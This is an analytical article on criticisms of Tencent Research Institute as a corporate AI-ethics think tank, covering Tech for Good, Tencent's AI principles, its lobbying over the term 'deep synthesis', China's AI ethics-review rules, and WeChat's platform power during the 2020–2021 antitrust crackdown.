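# Criticisms of Tencent Research Institute as a Corporate Think Tank on AI Ethics

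## What the institute is and what its critics say

Tencent Research Institute is the in-house policy and social research unit of Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns the messaging app WeChat. It publishes on artificial intelligence, data, platform regulation and the social effects of technology. Its dean is also a Tencent vice president. Tencent has a stake in nearly everything the institute studies, so observers have asked what purpose the institute's work on AI ethics serves. Few have written about the institute by name, and most published criticism concerns Tencent or Chinese technology companies as a group.

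Tencent was founded in 1998, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. Tencent's *About Us* says the company's communication services connect more than a billion people. Its messaging app WeChat, whose Chinese version is called Weixin, also handles payments, carries the public accounts through which media and businesses publish, and runs small apps from outside developers. Tencent also sells games, advertising, cloud computing and financial services. New Chinese rules on data, games, payments or algorithms therefore usually apply to Tencent.

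### The institute's work and its place in the company

Tencent Research Institute calls itself "a public strategy research unit of Tencent" in the author note on the Porchlight Books page *Caict*. The note lists Tencent's products and "huge data asset" among the institute's advantages and describes its aim as the "healthy, orderly development" of the digital economy and society. The institute's website groups its research into law and policy, digital society, and industrial economy. Its English papers from April 2020 cover topics including quantum computing, telecommuting, and fairness in AI hiring. Two others deal with competition between companies over data and with the internet clause of China's unfair-competition law, both of which bear directly on how a platform may treat its rivals.

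The institute presented Tencent's ethical principles for AI (ARCC) in the slides *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020). It has since published a report on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can follow. Its 2024 report on the security and ethics of large models covers value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match human values. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, featured that report in *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment*.

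The policy institute shares its English name with an older engineering laboratory, which Tencent opened in the 2000s after spending more than RMB 100 million. Tencent's chief architect, Zheng Quanzhan, led the laboratory, and its six groups worked on areas including storage, data analysis and Chinese language processing. The laboratory built technology for products, and its budget does not indicate the size of the policy institute's.

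The policy institute's audience includes the state. The Porchlight note pairs it with a law research centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which gives legislative and policy advice to government departments. Ding told McKinsey that Tencent wrote a 500-page book on China's AI strategy with CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. The institute also tries to reach academics and the public. In May 2026 it held a forum with the University of Hong Kong (HKU) law faculty that drew more than 300 guests. According to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026), the programme included a research report on how AI changes organisations, a session on the ethical limits of medical AI, and a case study of WorkBuddy, a Tencent product.

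The dean, Si Xiao, also uses the name Jason Si. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's CV, *Jason Si*, describes a Tencent vice president who oversees the company's policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. Si also edits the journal *Internet Frontiers* and holds posts at five universities, including Peking and Tsinghua, where Si supervises graduate students. Earlier biographies show roles closer to the company's advocacy. The Family Online Safety Institute's undated *Jason Si* describes Si as Tencent's vice general legal counsel as well as dean. Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* lists Si as both dean and Director of Public Policy, so the same person ran the research and, at least for a while, the function that argues Tencent's case on policy.

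It is less clear whom Si reports to. The best evidence is an undated biography from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. It describes Guo Kaitian as a senior vice president who led the formation of the institute, chairs it, and has overseen Tencent's public policy, legal affairs, marketing and public relations since 2007. The institute therefore probably answers to the executive who manages those departments, but that is an inference from job titles, and the arrangement may have changed. Tencent's published list of business groups does not include the institute.

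Tencent does not appear to publish the institute's budget or any rules on who approves its reports before release. In one documented case of editorial control, Tencent removed an article by one of the institute's researchers during Beijing's crackdown on large technology companies, as Feng reported in *Tencent censors article on China's widening tech gap with US*.

### How "Tech for Good" became Tencent's mission

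The institute's best-known product is the slogan 科技向善, roughly "technology towards good", which appears in English as "Tech for Good" or "Tech for Social Good". According to Si's CV, Si started the project, and the institute's page *Tech for Good* dates it from 2017. According to the page, the idea is to spread the benefits of new technology as widely as possible and to take enough responsibility in products and services to prevent misuse. In practice, the project has consisted of an annual forum, studies of user behaviour, case studies and an award.

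Zhou Yu, a journalist at the Chinese business site Huxiu, gave the fullest chronology in a July 2019 article. Jordan Schneider published an English translation, made with Ding, in *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*. Zhou also dates the slogan's first use, inside the company, to 2017. Tencent's corporate responsibility report for 2017 includes a message from the co-founder Chen Yidan with the slogan in its title. The slogan first appeared publicly on 20 January 2018 at an institute event on "overload", where Tencent's former chief technology officer, Zhang Zhidong, spoke. It reached a wider audience at the institute's second annual meeting, on 11 January 2019, where Guo spoke. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), Tencent's chief executive, also wrote an article under the slogan for a special issue of *The Economist*, but Zhou thought Ma's version was limited to charity.

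Tencent's report on its twentieth year, *腾讯二十 向善而行* (2019), described an effort to work the slogan into the corporate vision and mission. In March 2019 Ma, a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, took the slogan there as a policy proposal. He asked the state to write ethical guidelines for new technologies together with companies, scholars and the public, and to support self-regulation by industry. The proposal also called for faster work on data and AI law and for teaching technology ethics, according to Chen Chao's *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (2019).

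Accounts differ somewhat on whether Tencent adopted Tech for Good as its vision and mission in May 2019. Zhou writes that Ma announced the new vision and mission in a WeChat post on 4 May, and calls it the first time Ma had endorsed the institute's efforts. Pandaily's *Tencent's Pony Ma Declares Company's New Mission And Vision Statement* treated the change as settled. But according to Chen's report of Ma's speech at the Digital China Summit on 6 May, Ma only expressed the hope that Tech for Good would become Tencent's vision and mission. In late July, Zhou found the old wording still on Tencent's website and asked whether the company had officially announced anything.

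Tencent's formal statement *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019), issued on 11 November 2019 for the company's twenty-first anniversary, made that phrase both its mission and its vision. The Caixin reporter Ding Yi (2019) covered it the next day in *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society*. Tencent's social value report for 2025, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, keeps the phrase and adds "AI for good" as its extension.

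In under two years, a theme from the institute's events became Tencent's mission. The institute therefore influenced the company's language, but this doesn't show whether any product changed.

Schneider tied Ma's interest in corporate responsibility to the government's freeze on approvals for making money from games, which hurt Tencent's earnings. The freeze could well be why Ma, the chief executive, took up the idea, but it cannot be the idea's source, because it began in March 2018, about two months after the institute publicly launched the slogan.

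### Corporate think tanks and ethics-washing

A corporate think tank is a policy research body that is owned by, or depends on funding from, a company with interests in the policies it studies. The institute is clearly one. The term describes its ownership, and a corporate think tank can do good or bad work.

Ethics-washing is the accusation that an organization publishes ethical principles or research to gain trust or avoid regulation, without changing its conduct to match. The term took hold in European debate around 2018 and 2019, while the European Union was preparing its own guidelines on AI ethics. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, wrote in 2018 about ethics as an escape from regulation. In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, applied the term to the group's own guidelines, complaining that industry had too much weight in the group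 and that the text had lost its red lines. Chinese companies did not prompt this debate. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a review of Chinese academic articles, Zhu (2022) uses the term in Wagner's sense and notes that private companies and governments in general are suspected of ethics-washing.

The accusation that Tencent published principles without changing its conduct is hard to prove. The publication is easy to show, but a critic also needs evidence about Tencent's products before and after it, and some idea of what the company would have done anyway. A company under regulatory pressure might change a product and publish an ethics report in the same month without either causing the other.

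Sponsorship is a weaker but real reason for doubt. It doesn't make any particular finding false, but a sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask, which data they get and which results are published. Readers see only the published results, so they have good reason to check a company's study more carefully than an independent one, and to wonder about the studies that weren't released.

In his speech of 6 May 2019, Ma quoted an institute estimate that China's digital economy had reached 29.9 trillion yuan in 2018, a third of GDP. The institute had used data from Tencent and from partners including the delivery company Meituan, the ride-hailing company Didi and the retailer JD.com. A large estimate is useful to a chief executive who wants gentle regulation. Yet *Agility Over Stability*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2021), cites press coverage that put the share at nearly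 40% for 2020, so the institute's figure was hardly an outlier. The weak point is more likely the definition, since the estimate counted output produced using digital technology, which can include a great deal of ordinary business. A critic would have to make that case from the method, not from Tencent's sponsorship. That sponsorship also helped the research, since few outside researchers could have drawn on those companies' data.

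### Three criticisms and whom they name

One criticism is that the institute's ethics work does more to improve Tencent's image, or to shape regulation in its favour, than to change what Tencent does. A second is that, because the institute serves Tencent, it will not candidly examine the company's great platform power, meaning its ability to set terms for users, rivals and dependent businesses. A third is that the institute cannot speak freely, because Chinese content controls require companies to remove or prevent politically unacceptable material.

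Zhou's article is the sharpest piece that names the institute. In Schneider's translation, Zhou finds "a strong 'Government Relations' tendency" in Tech for Good from the beginning. The main evidence is a June 2019 article by Si in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School. Si's article presented Tech for Good as part of ordinary corporate social responsibility. Zhou also writes that the institute sits "relatively far from the center" of Tencent and cannot represent the company. This is weak evidence because it rests on one journalist's reading of an article and a conversation with Si.

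Both claims can be true, and they fit the job titles fairly well. A unit can be remote from the people who build WeChat but close to the people who deal with ministries. If that describes the institute, it is more likely to influence what Tencent tells regulators than the products it releases.

Feng's report on the deleted article also names the institute, but in that case Tencent deleted the article and the institute's researcher was the one affected. Zhu mentions the institute as a "semi-academic" channel on which a company invites influential scholars to publish, but does so to explain why the review excluded such articles, not to accuse the institute of ethics-washing. Zhu also records that the anthropologist Xiang Biao raised concerns about people's relations with algorithmic systems at a Tech for Good conference. The institute's project has evidently allowed some expression of unease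 about the industry's products, though an invited speaker's concerns did Tencent little harm.

Zhang gives the most developed account of how influence would work, and it is about companies. Chinese technology firms cannot finance election campaigns, and Zhang argues that they instead rely on "information intermediaries", meaning former officials they hire and academics they hire or sponsor. Tencent and other firms recruited former regulators, and Zhang notes that many such officials move into research centres or government relations departments. During the drafting of China's E-Commerce Law, which passed in 2018, internet companies paid for scholars' projects and conferences to win support against stricter early drafts. Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that regulators often consult the same academics who work closely with the companies.

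The institute looks a lot like such an intermediary, since it invites scholars, holds conferences and has a dean with posts at five universities. But Zhang's discussion of lobbying does not name it, and the resemblance is only a reason to look for evidence that it plays this role.

The count is less certain because the institute's work is sometimes attributed to Tencent as a whole. The institute announced its explainable AI report under the headline *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), which credits the report to Tencent. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* likewise attributed a white paper on AI to the company. A critic who writes "Tencent" may therefore be referring to the institute's work. Schneider's comment that Tencent's social responsibility work was more about appeasing the government than the people could be an example, but it names only the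 company.

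## Whether its AI ethics work changes conduct or shapes regulation for Tencent

A critic who accuses Tencent of ethics-washing needs a promise specific enough to check against the company's conduct. The obvious place to look is ARCC, the set of AI principles Tencent issued in 2018, which stands for available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Tencent Research Institute explained what each principle requires in slides from April 2020.

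"Available" means that AI should benefit as many people as possible and respect human dignity, and that developers should use representative data and take technical steps to remove bias. "Reliable" means that AI should be tested, secured against attack, and designed from the start to protect privacy. "Controllable" means that people should be responsible for what AI does and that its benefits should substantially outweigh its risks. This principle also covers hypothetical systems with general or superhuman intelligence, which should serve humanity.

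Of the four principles, "comprehensible" is the most useful to a critic because it gives users rights to claim. Under it, people should learn what an AI system is for and where its limits lie, be able to challenge its decisions, and get a remedy if AI harms them. But the slides require explanations only "where appropriate", and say these need not include the full algorithm and can take intellectual property into account. Some of these limits are sensible, since a complete list of a model's calculations would explain nothing to most users, but they also let Tencent decide when it has to explain anything.

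### From ARCC to the current principles

In 2021 Rebecca Arcesati examined Chinese corporate AI ethics in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study for MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China. Arcesati judged Tencent's principles the most detailed that any Chinese company had developed. But few companies had turned such commitments into procedures, and their principles and research mostly lacked measures for dealing with the problems they identified. Arcesati thought the intentions were in good faith but left open whether the declarations changed product development or only improved reputations. Companies had reason to act because they wanted to avoid a backlash from regulators or the public, but safeguards take time and money.

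The criticism was about Chinese companies in general, with Tencent as one example, and is now more than five years old. Tencent has since changed its principles and now lists five Responsible AI Principles: AI should serve humanity; Tencent refines its risk governance; it has a mechanism for identifying and responding to risks; it tells users about AI's capabilities and limits; and it works with the industry on standards.

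The list includes no responsible body, specific test, published result or consequence for a breach. Four of the five principles describe things Tencent says it already does, so they are hard to break. The nearest equivalent to "comprehensible" is the promise to give users clear explanations or labels so that they know what to expect. On paper, users have lost the right to challenge a decision and the remedy for victims, which were in the 2020 slides. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the slides expanded on ARCC and the current list is only a page long.

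Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) describes an AI Technical Committee of technical leads from the business groups, which assesses the security of AI projects and oversees working groups on trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms. Technical, legal, security and operations staff review models together before launch. Tencent also describes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and monitoring after release. Its cloud business is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

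These are the kind of procedures that Arcesati found missing in 2021, so that finding needs updating. Tencent still doesn't publish the results of these procedures, however. The chapter on responsible AI gives no test results, no example of a product that a review stopped or altered, and no penalty for a team that ignores the rules. With AI in more than 700 product use cases, Tencent ought to have an example. The same report's cybersecurity commitments are much more concrete and easier to check. Staff must contain an intrusion within 30 minutes and deal with critical vulnerabilities within two hours.

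Naming an ethics committee doesn't guarantee a change in conduct either. The facial recognition company Megvii had an AI ethics committee that supposedly advised the board and investigated complaints, but one listed member told MERICS he had never joined.

The best evidence that ARCC reached Tencent's procedures comes from an investor, Federated Hermes. According to its *Tencent case study* (2023), Tencent introduced an AI Data Security Management Policy in 2023 that was guided by the four ARCC principles and binding on all its businesses. The policy covers matters such as collecting no more data than necessary. This documented step from principle to internal rule counts against the strongest version of the ethics-washing charge. However, the policy is a rule, not a product change, and Tencent checked the case study for accuracy before publication. The policy's cause is also uncertain, because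 Federated Hermes had pressed Tencent on AI ethics since January 2019 and China had since passed a personal data law. In May 2019, Federated Hermes was still recommending that Tencent adopt its own AI principles, though ARCC already existed, so the investor either hadn't noticed ARCC or didn't think it was enough.

### Following "comprehensible" into a product

The institute's later work on the subject of the "comprehensible" principle is a good place to look for an effect on products. On 21 January 2022, Tencent Research Institute released a report on explainable AI, whose title refers to the ideas and practice of opening the algorithmic "black box". According to Federated Hermes, the report covers regulation, development principles and industry practice. In its corporate responsibility report for 2021, Tencent (2022) credited the work to a cross-disciplinary AI research team.

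In March 2022 the institute organised a forum with Tencent AI Lab, one of the company's research laboratories. According to the programme in Jiqizhixin (2022), a researcher from each presented Tencent's results on trustworthy AI. The laboratory's chief scientist for medical AI then joined a discussion of explainability and its legal requirements, chaired by an institute researcher. Zhou, the Huxiu journalist, had described the institute as far from Tencent's centre in 2019, but by 2022 it was at least talking to people who build the company's AI.

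No public record appears to show that Tencent changed a product because of the report. WeChat lets users opt out of personalised advertising, but Tencent introduced that option in 2018, before the report. In its latest report, Tencent says it is continuously improving the explainability of its algorithms, but it names no product or measure of improvement.

Even if a change in Tencent's conduct in 2022 were well documented, new regulation could also explain it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, had published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, dates the signing of the final version to 31 December, three weeks before the institute's report. From March 2022, users could turn off algorithmic recommendations and ask for an explanation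 when an algorithm had a major effect on their rights. If Tencent began explaining its systems better that spring, it was probably complying with the law. The institute may have done useful work in helping it comply, but the report would not then be the reason for the change.

The report may still have had an effect that outsiders cannot see. Companies rarely publish the reasons for a design decision, and advice a researcher gives in a meeting leaves no public record. Tencent could settle the matter fairly easily by describing one case in which a product team followed the institute's advice without being legally required to.

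The institute's 2026 work on chatbots for vulnerable users raises the same difficulty. Tencent's report on 2025 came too early to record any resulting change, and nothing public seems to connect the research to a new safeguard. Five government departments also issued rules for human-like AI services that hold sustained emotional conversations with users. The rules appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). If Tencent made a chatbot more careful with distressed users that summer, it might have done so to comply with the rules. A safeguard that came before the rules, or went further than they require, would be better evidence of the institute's influence.

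### What the ethics review rules require

Since April 2026 Chinese companies have also had detailed rules on AI ethics review. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued them on a trial basis, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has a full translation. The rules build on a general system of science ethics review from 2023. They apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order.

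A company doing such work must set up an ethics committee with its own staff and funding and ensure that it can work independently. The committee must include experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. Tencent describes its AI Technical Committee as consisting of technical leads, so that committee would not meet the membership requirement on its own. Tencent may well have another body for this purpose.

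The person in charge of a project applies to the committee with a description of the algorithm, the data sources, the intended users and the ethical risks. In the ordinary procedure at least five members must meet, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, with extensions for complex cases. It then reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year. The committee has to consider:

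- human well-being, including the balance of risks and benefits
- fairness in training data and algorithms
- whether users can control the system and whether it copes with unusual conditions
- transparency and explainability
- records that allow someone to trace responsibility
- privacy

That list includes much of ARCC. "Comprehensible" now has a legal counterpart, since a committee must ask whether the developer has reasonably disclosed how the system works and used effective technical means to make it more explainable. Principles like these were common in China and abroad, so the overlap doesn't show that ARCC influenced the rules.

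Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News lists three categories: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems able to mobilise or guide public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety is at stake. Tencent's social and media products could plausibly fall into the second. But the rules allow an exemption for recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services that the state already registers or approves, if that process includes an ethics check. Such services make up much of what Tencent offers the public, so outside experts may review less of its work than the list suggests.

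Companies must register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports, and violations can bring penalties under existing data, cybersecurity and science laws. The rules don't require companies to publish their committees' decisions. The rules are also very new, and in May 2026 the ministry began a pilot in selected regions to work out how to apply them, as reported in Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). For now, the state may learn a good deal more about Tencent's ethics reviews, but outside critics may still learn little.

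### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

The evidence that the institute affected regulation is much better than the evidence that it affected products. The evidence on regulation comes mainly from Sheehan, who worked backwards from the text of China's AI rules to find where their terms and provisions came from.

In February 2019 an internet user put the face of the actress Yang Mi into a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video went viral, and the user withdrew it within two days and apologised. By April a subcommittee of China's legislature had proposed banning the use of information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC responded in November with rules that required labels on false audio and video made with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.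 The usual Chinese term for the problem was 深度伪造, a translation of "deepfake" that keeps the sense of forgery.

Tencent had a lot to lose from a harsh response to AI-generated media. It owned streaming platforms, a film studio and some of the world's most successful games, all of which could use it. In May 2020 the institute published a report on AI-generated content that declared 2020 the first year of commercial "deep synthesis" (深度合成). The report called the use of "deepfake" for all such media unscientific and stigmatising, and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative. It also described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare.

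It also covered fraud, misinformation and election interference, and reviewed American, European and Chinese rules. The institute accepted that some regulation might be necessary. But it denied that the technology would erode truth in society, and urged governments not to rush and to leave room for useful applications.

Sheehan found that the term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. Tencent Research Institute kept using it, announcing in the headline of a July 2020 article that "AI deep synthesis" had entered China's Civil Code for the first time, although the proposed amendment referred to fabrication. That December, the Communist Party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it called for regulation. But the CAC's January 2022 draft used "deep synthesis" in its title and text, as did the final rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deepfake" appeared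 only in an article accompanying the regulation.

People often confuse the May report with Tencent's AI white paper of July 2020. Si released the white paper at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 10 July, and the speech published by Tencent Research Institute describes it as Tencent's first comprehensive account of AI. The paper mainly discussed AI as infrastructure for the whole economy, but it had a section on deep synthesis in digital media. Tencent also used it to ask lawmakers to weigh international competition and the economic value of technology. MIT Technology Review found in it an appeal to regulators to "be prudent" about deepfakes. The commentary *Deepfakes for Good* noted Tencent's vested interest, since the company released commercial AI platforms alongside the paper. Si signed the preface as the institute's dean, so the two documents belong to the same effort, but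 Sheehan's argument about the term is based on the May report.

### How much influence the case shows

The timing strongly suggests that the term "deep synthesis" came from the institute. The term was unusual and had a short history, whereas a regulator could easily have come up with a phrase like "AI-generated content" without help.

How the term reached the draft is unknown. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or that it spread through policy discussion until regulators picked it up. A third possibility is that it came through the technical committee on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms that an industry alliance had set up at the CAC's request. CAICT, the state think tank with which Tencent had written a book on AI, led the committee. It held workshops with leading platform companies, and from January 2020 it asked companies for descriptions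 of deepfake software and for recommendations. There is no direct evidence that the term came through the committee.

It's also unclear whether Tencent got a better regulation. Sheehan thinks the report may have partly backfired. Regulators had mainly been worried about face-swapping, but the institute described a much wider field to show how many good uses the technology had. The final rules covered that wider field, including AI-generated text and image editing. They required providers to watermark generated content, label anything that might mislead the public, meet duties on political content and, in some cases, carry out security assessments. More of Tencent's business may therefore have come under regulation than if the institute had kept the old term. But the CAC may have planned broad rules from the start, in which case the report changed little except the name.

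The rules did not shut down the business. In April 2023, Tencent Cloud was charging 1,000 yuan for synthetic videos of people made from a three-minute clip and 100 spoken sentences, according to BeInCrypto's *Chinese Tech Giant Tencent to Offer Users Deepfakes* (2023). It is unclear whether a regulation written around "deepfakes" would have prevented this.

This episode is better described as lobbying through research than as ethics-washing. Ethics-washing concerns a company's account of its own conduct, while the May report was mainly about how the state should describe and regulate a technology. The report could have influenced the CAC even if Tencent's own products were beyond reproach. In lobbying through research, a company publishes a study that moves the policy debate towards its interests, which it can do without making a false statement. Sheehan considered the report well researched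 and technically sophisticated, and thought "deep synthesis" was the more accurate term for AI-generated media as a whole.

Whether this is objectionable depends largely on who else gets heard. The CAC had limited technical expertise and could consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, so some industry research was bound to reach it. Research could also influence the CAC without corporate money. Its rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers because a 2020 magazine exposé, drawing on sociologists' research, caused a public outcry. But people whose faces appear in fake videos had no research unit comparable to Tencent's to argue that "deepfake" was the right word.

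Other companies do similar things. In 2015 the economist Alan Krueger and Uber's Jonathan Hall published a study of the company's "driver-partners", Uber's term for workers whose employment status was in dispute. Readers could see that one author worked for Uber, just as they could tell from the institute's name who owned it. The American sugar industry did far worse when it paid Harvard researchers for a 1967 review that played down the link between sugar and heart disease. The review did not disclose the payment, which historians uncovered decades later. The institute's report looks much more like the Uber study. Any private contact between Tencent and the CAC about the term remains hidden, and it is fair to ask about because Si was once Tencent's director of public policy.

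## Tech for Good, platform power and the crackdown of 2020–2022

Tencent had a commercial interest in how the state regulated synthetic media, but it has a much larger one in competition and data rules, because they determine what it may do with WeChat.

### What Tencent controls through WeChat

In 2021 more than 450 million people a day used WeChat's mini programs, small apps that outside developers run inside WeChat, according to Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告（2021）*. Tencent also cites an estimate by CAICT, a state think tank, that WeChat gave rise to 36.84 million job opportunities in 2020. Tencent reasonably counts these opportunities as a social benefit, but the estimate also gives a rough idea of how many people earn money on terms that Tencent can change.

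Tencent's reach extends well beyond the app. In early 2021 WeChat Pay had about 40% of China's mobile payments, behind Alipay's 55%, according to the Financial Times' *Tencent confirms talks with Chinese antitrust regulators*. Tencent had invested $12 billion in 163 start-ups in 2020, and analysts at Bernstein valued its whole portfolio at roughly $260 billion. Tencent's chief strategy officer replied that these were mostly minority stakes. Even so, the competition lawyer Fujio Kawashima (2020), in *中国における電子商取引分野に関する法規制*, wrote that new businesses such as ride-hailing and food delivery were forming two groups, one around Alibaba and one around Tencent.

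The clearest use of this power is blocking a rival's links. People in China share shopping pages and videos with friends on WeChat, where links normally open in WeChat's own browser, so Tencent can refuse to load the page. The friend then has to copy the address and open it outside WeChat, and many people won't bother. The rival loses visitors even though its product is no worse. Tencent did this for years to Alibaba's shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, and to Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Any messaging service has to block some links, such as those to scams, but that hardly explains blocking the country's largest shopping sites. Alibaba was no more open, since its sites did not accept WeChat Pay.

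In February 2021 Douyin sued Tencent for 90 million yuan in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. It alleged that Tencent had abused a dominant position by stopping users of WeChat and QQ, Tencent's older messaging service, from sharing Douyin content. Tencent denied this and accused Douyin of obtaining WeChat users' data improperly. Qu and Feng, in *China antitrust*, consider data ownership the central issue in the dispute.

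Douyin's owner, ByteDance, also wrote a report on Tencent's anti-competitive behaviour, signed it in April and released it almost two months later. In a comment published by Singapore Management University, the computer scientist Zhu Feida suspected that ByteDance had timed the release to put more pressure on Tencent while regulators were active. The timing, even if deliberate, has no bearing on whether Tencent blocked the links.

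The court had still not heard the case by June 2023, according to *中國互聯網行業反壟斷監管常態化的挑戰* (Liu Xu, 2023). Liu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, also cites figures showing that Channels, the short-video service inside WeChat that competes with Douyin, had more than 800 million active users in June 2022, compared with Douyin's 680 million. These figures don't measure the effect of the blocking, because Channels might have grown quickly anyway given how many people use WeChat.

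Tencent had already won one dispute of this kind. In 2010 it stopped QQ, which had more than 600 million users, from running alongside antivirus software from its rival Qihoo 360. Regulators stepped in and the block lasted less than two days, but Qihoo's software lost nearly 10% of its users. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court ruled that Tencent was not dominant. Kawashima (2022) explains in *中国におけるデジタルプラットフォーム事業者の規制強化* that the court put Tencent's market share at 80% but considered the market fast-moving and easy to enter. Liu thinks the ruling encouraged other internet companies to take risks with competition law.

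### The institute's conflict of interest

Tencent Research Institute posted its English papers on data competition and the internet clause of the unfair-competition law on 22 April 2020, before the crackdown and ten months before Douyin sued. Legislators added the clause in 2017. It forbids a company to use technical means to disrupt a rival's online product, for instance by pressing users to uninstall that product or maliciously making its own product incompatible with it.

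Tencent had been on both sides of such disputes. It had shut out Qihoo's software, and it had won 5 million yuan from Qihoo over a program that interfered with QQ. The clause could therefore protect Tencent or restrain it, and the institute had a conflict of interest whatever position it took on it.

Whether the papers favour Tencent depends on their arguments about a few specific points, and the conflict doesn't establish that they do. A paper would help Tencent if it excluded link blocking from "malicious incompatibility", or if it treated users' profiles and contacts as an asset of the platform that collected them. Arguing that users may take that data to a competitor would work against Tencent's interests. It also matters whether the papers disclose Tencent's own lawsuits.

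The institute's work on responsible products provides some evidence that it overlooked how Tencent treats other companies. In 2020 the institute and three Tencent departments set up a way to assess products for "digital responsibility". Tencent lists safety, health, inclusion and friendliness as the four criteria, which cover matters such as privacy, users' wellbeing and access for disabled people. None covers the treatment of rivals or of businesses that depend on WeChat, so a product could do well on all four while blocking a competitor's links.

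An innocent explanation is that Tencent designed the assessment around individual users. The institute has also written about competition elsewhere. Still, the institute helped define responsibility for Tencent's products, and that definition left out the company's market power.

### Pressure before the crackdown

Tencent's serious trouble with the state began in 2018, when regulators stopped approving new games for about nine months. Without approval, a company could not charge for a game in China. Officials were worried about gaming addiction among children.

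Zhou Yu wrote the Huxiu essay on Tech for Good the following year. Schneider's translation dates it to 24 July 2019, but TechNode's *Tencent wants to do good* gives 25 June. TechNode published its own version on 12 July, so the June date is more likely.

Zhou sees a "Government Relations" tendency in the slogan and places the institute far from Tencent's centre. Most of the essay, though, makes a business argument. Zhou compares online disputes to industrial pollution, a by-product that companies ignored while they were growing. Courts are too slow and expensive for most victims of a faulty product or a data leak, so Zhou wants technology companies to settle such disputes themselves. This would benefit the companies because new users had become scarce and expensive to acquire, and a company that kept disappointing its users would lose them to competitors.

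Zhou was not enthusiastic about regulation either, and thought that government intervention often ended in disaster for both companies and users. The "Government Relations" remark therefore reads more like disappointment that a potentially useful idea had turned into a message for officials than a complaint that Tencent was escaping rules it deserved.

Schneider thought Tencent's social responsibility work aimed to appease the government more than the people, because Chinese consumers had not turned against technology companies and WeChat had not had a scandal like Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. Schneider expected Tencent to face much worse trouble once WeChat had such a scandal, but the worse trouble that came within two years was from the state.

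### What regulators did to Tencent

Until the autumn of 2020, China's antitrust authorities had never publicly penalised a Chinese internet company. That December, Communist Party leaders made it a priority to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital".

Many people trace the change to an October 2020 speech in which Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators. Kawashima doubts this, because the draft antitrust guidelines for platforms published in November were too detailed to write in a few weeks. Kawashima points instead to April 2020, when the social network Weibo, in which Alibaba held a large stake, hid posts about an Alibaba executive's affair. Kawashima infers that officials who had protected the platforms then began to see them as intruding on the party's control of public opinion, though the officials' discussions were closed.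 The regulator's findings could still be right if the trigger was political, and Kawashima also considers the enforcement overdue, since rivals, merchants and users had complained for years.

The first penalties were for mergers. Companies must report large mergers to the State Administration for Market Regulation before completing them, and internet companies often hadn't. Many used offshore holding structures, and the authorities had generally not accepted filings from such companies. On 14 December 2020 the regulator fined three companies, one of them effectively a Tencent subsidiary, 500,000 yuan each. In March 2021 it fined Tencent over a stake in the education company Yuanfudao, and Pony Ma confirmed that Tencent was working with regulators on "sorting out some of these past investments". Feng reported in *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes 'tech for good' at Shanghai AI conference* that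 the regulator announced 22 more fines in July, five of them for Tencent. Each fine equalled about half a minute of Tencent's revenue at the end of 2020.

Two decisions in July 2021 mattered far more. On 10 July the regulator blocked a merger between Huya and Douyu, which stream video games live. Tencent held about 70% of Huya and 40% of Douyu. The two companies together had 70% of the game-streaming market by revenue and 80% by active users, while Tencent had over 40% of the market for operating online games. The regulator reasoned that Tencent could deny game rights to competing streaming services and deny advertising on its streams to competing games. It rejected the concessions Tencent offered, and Kawashima criticises it for not explaining in the decision why they were inadequate.

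On 24 July the regulator found that Tencent's 2016 purchase of China Music Corporation had reduced competition. When the purchase took place, the two companies' streaming services together had over 80% of users and over 70% of music rights. The regulator gave Tencent 30 days to end its exclusive licences with music companies, and Tencent had done so by 31 August. The law also allowed the regulator to undo the purchase, but it did not.

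In August attention moved to children. On the 3rd the *Economic Information Daily*, a newspaper run by the state news agency Xinhua, called video games "spiritual opium" and singled out Tencent. The company's shares fell by at least 10% that morning, according to *Chinese newspaper publishes, and then deletes, report* (Deng, Zhou and Shen, 2021). The newspaper deleted the article at noon and reposted it by evening without the phrase.

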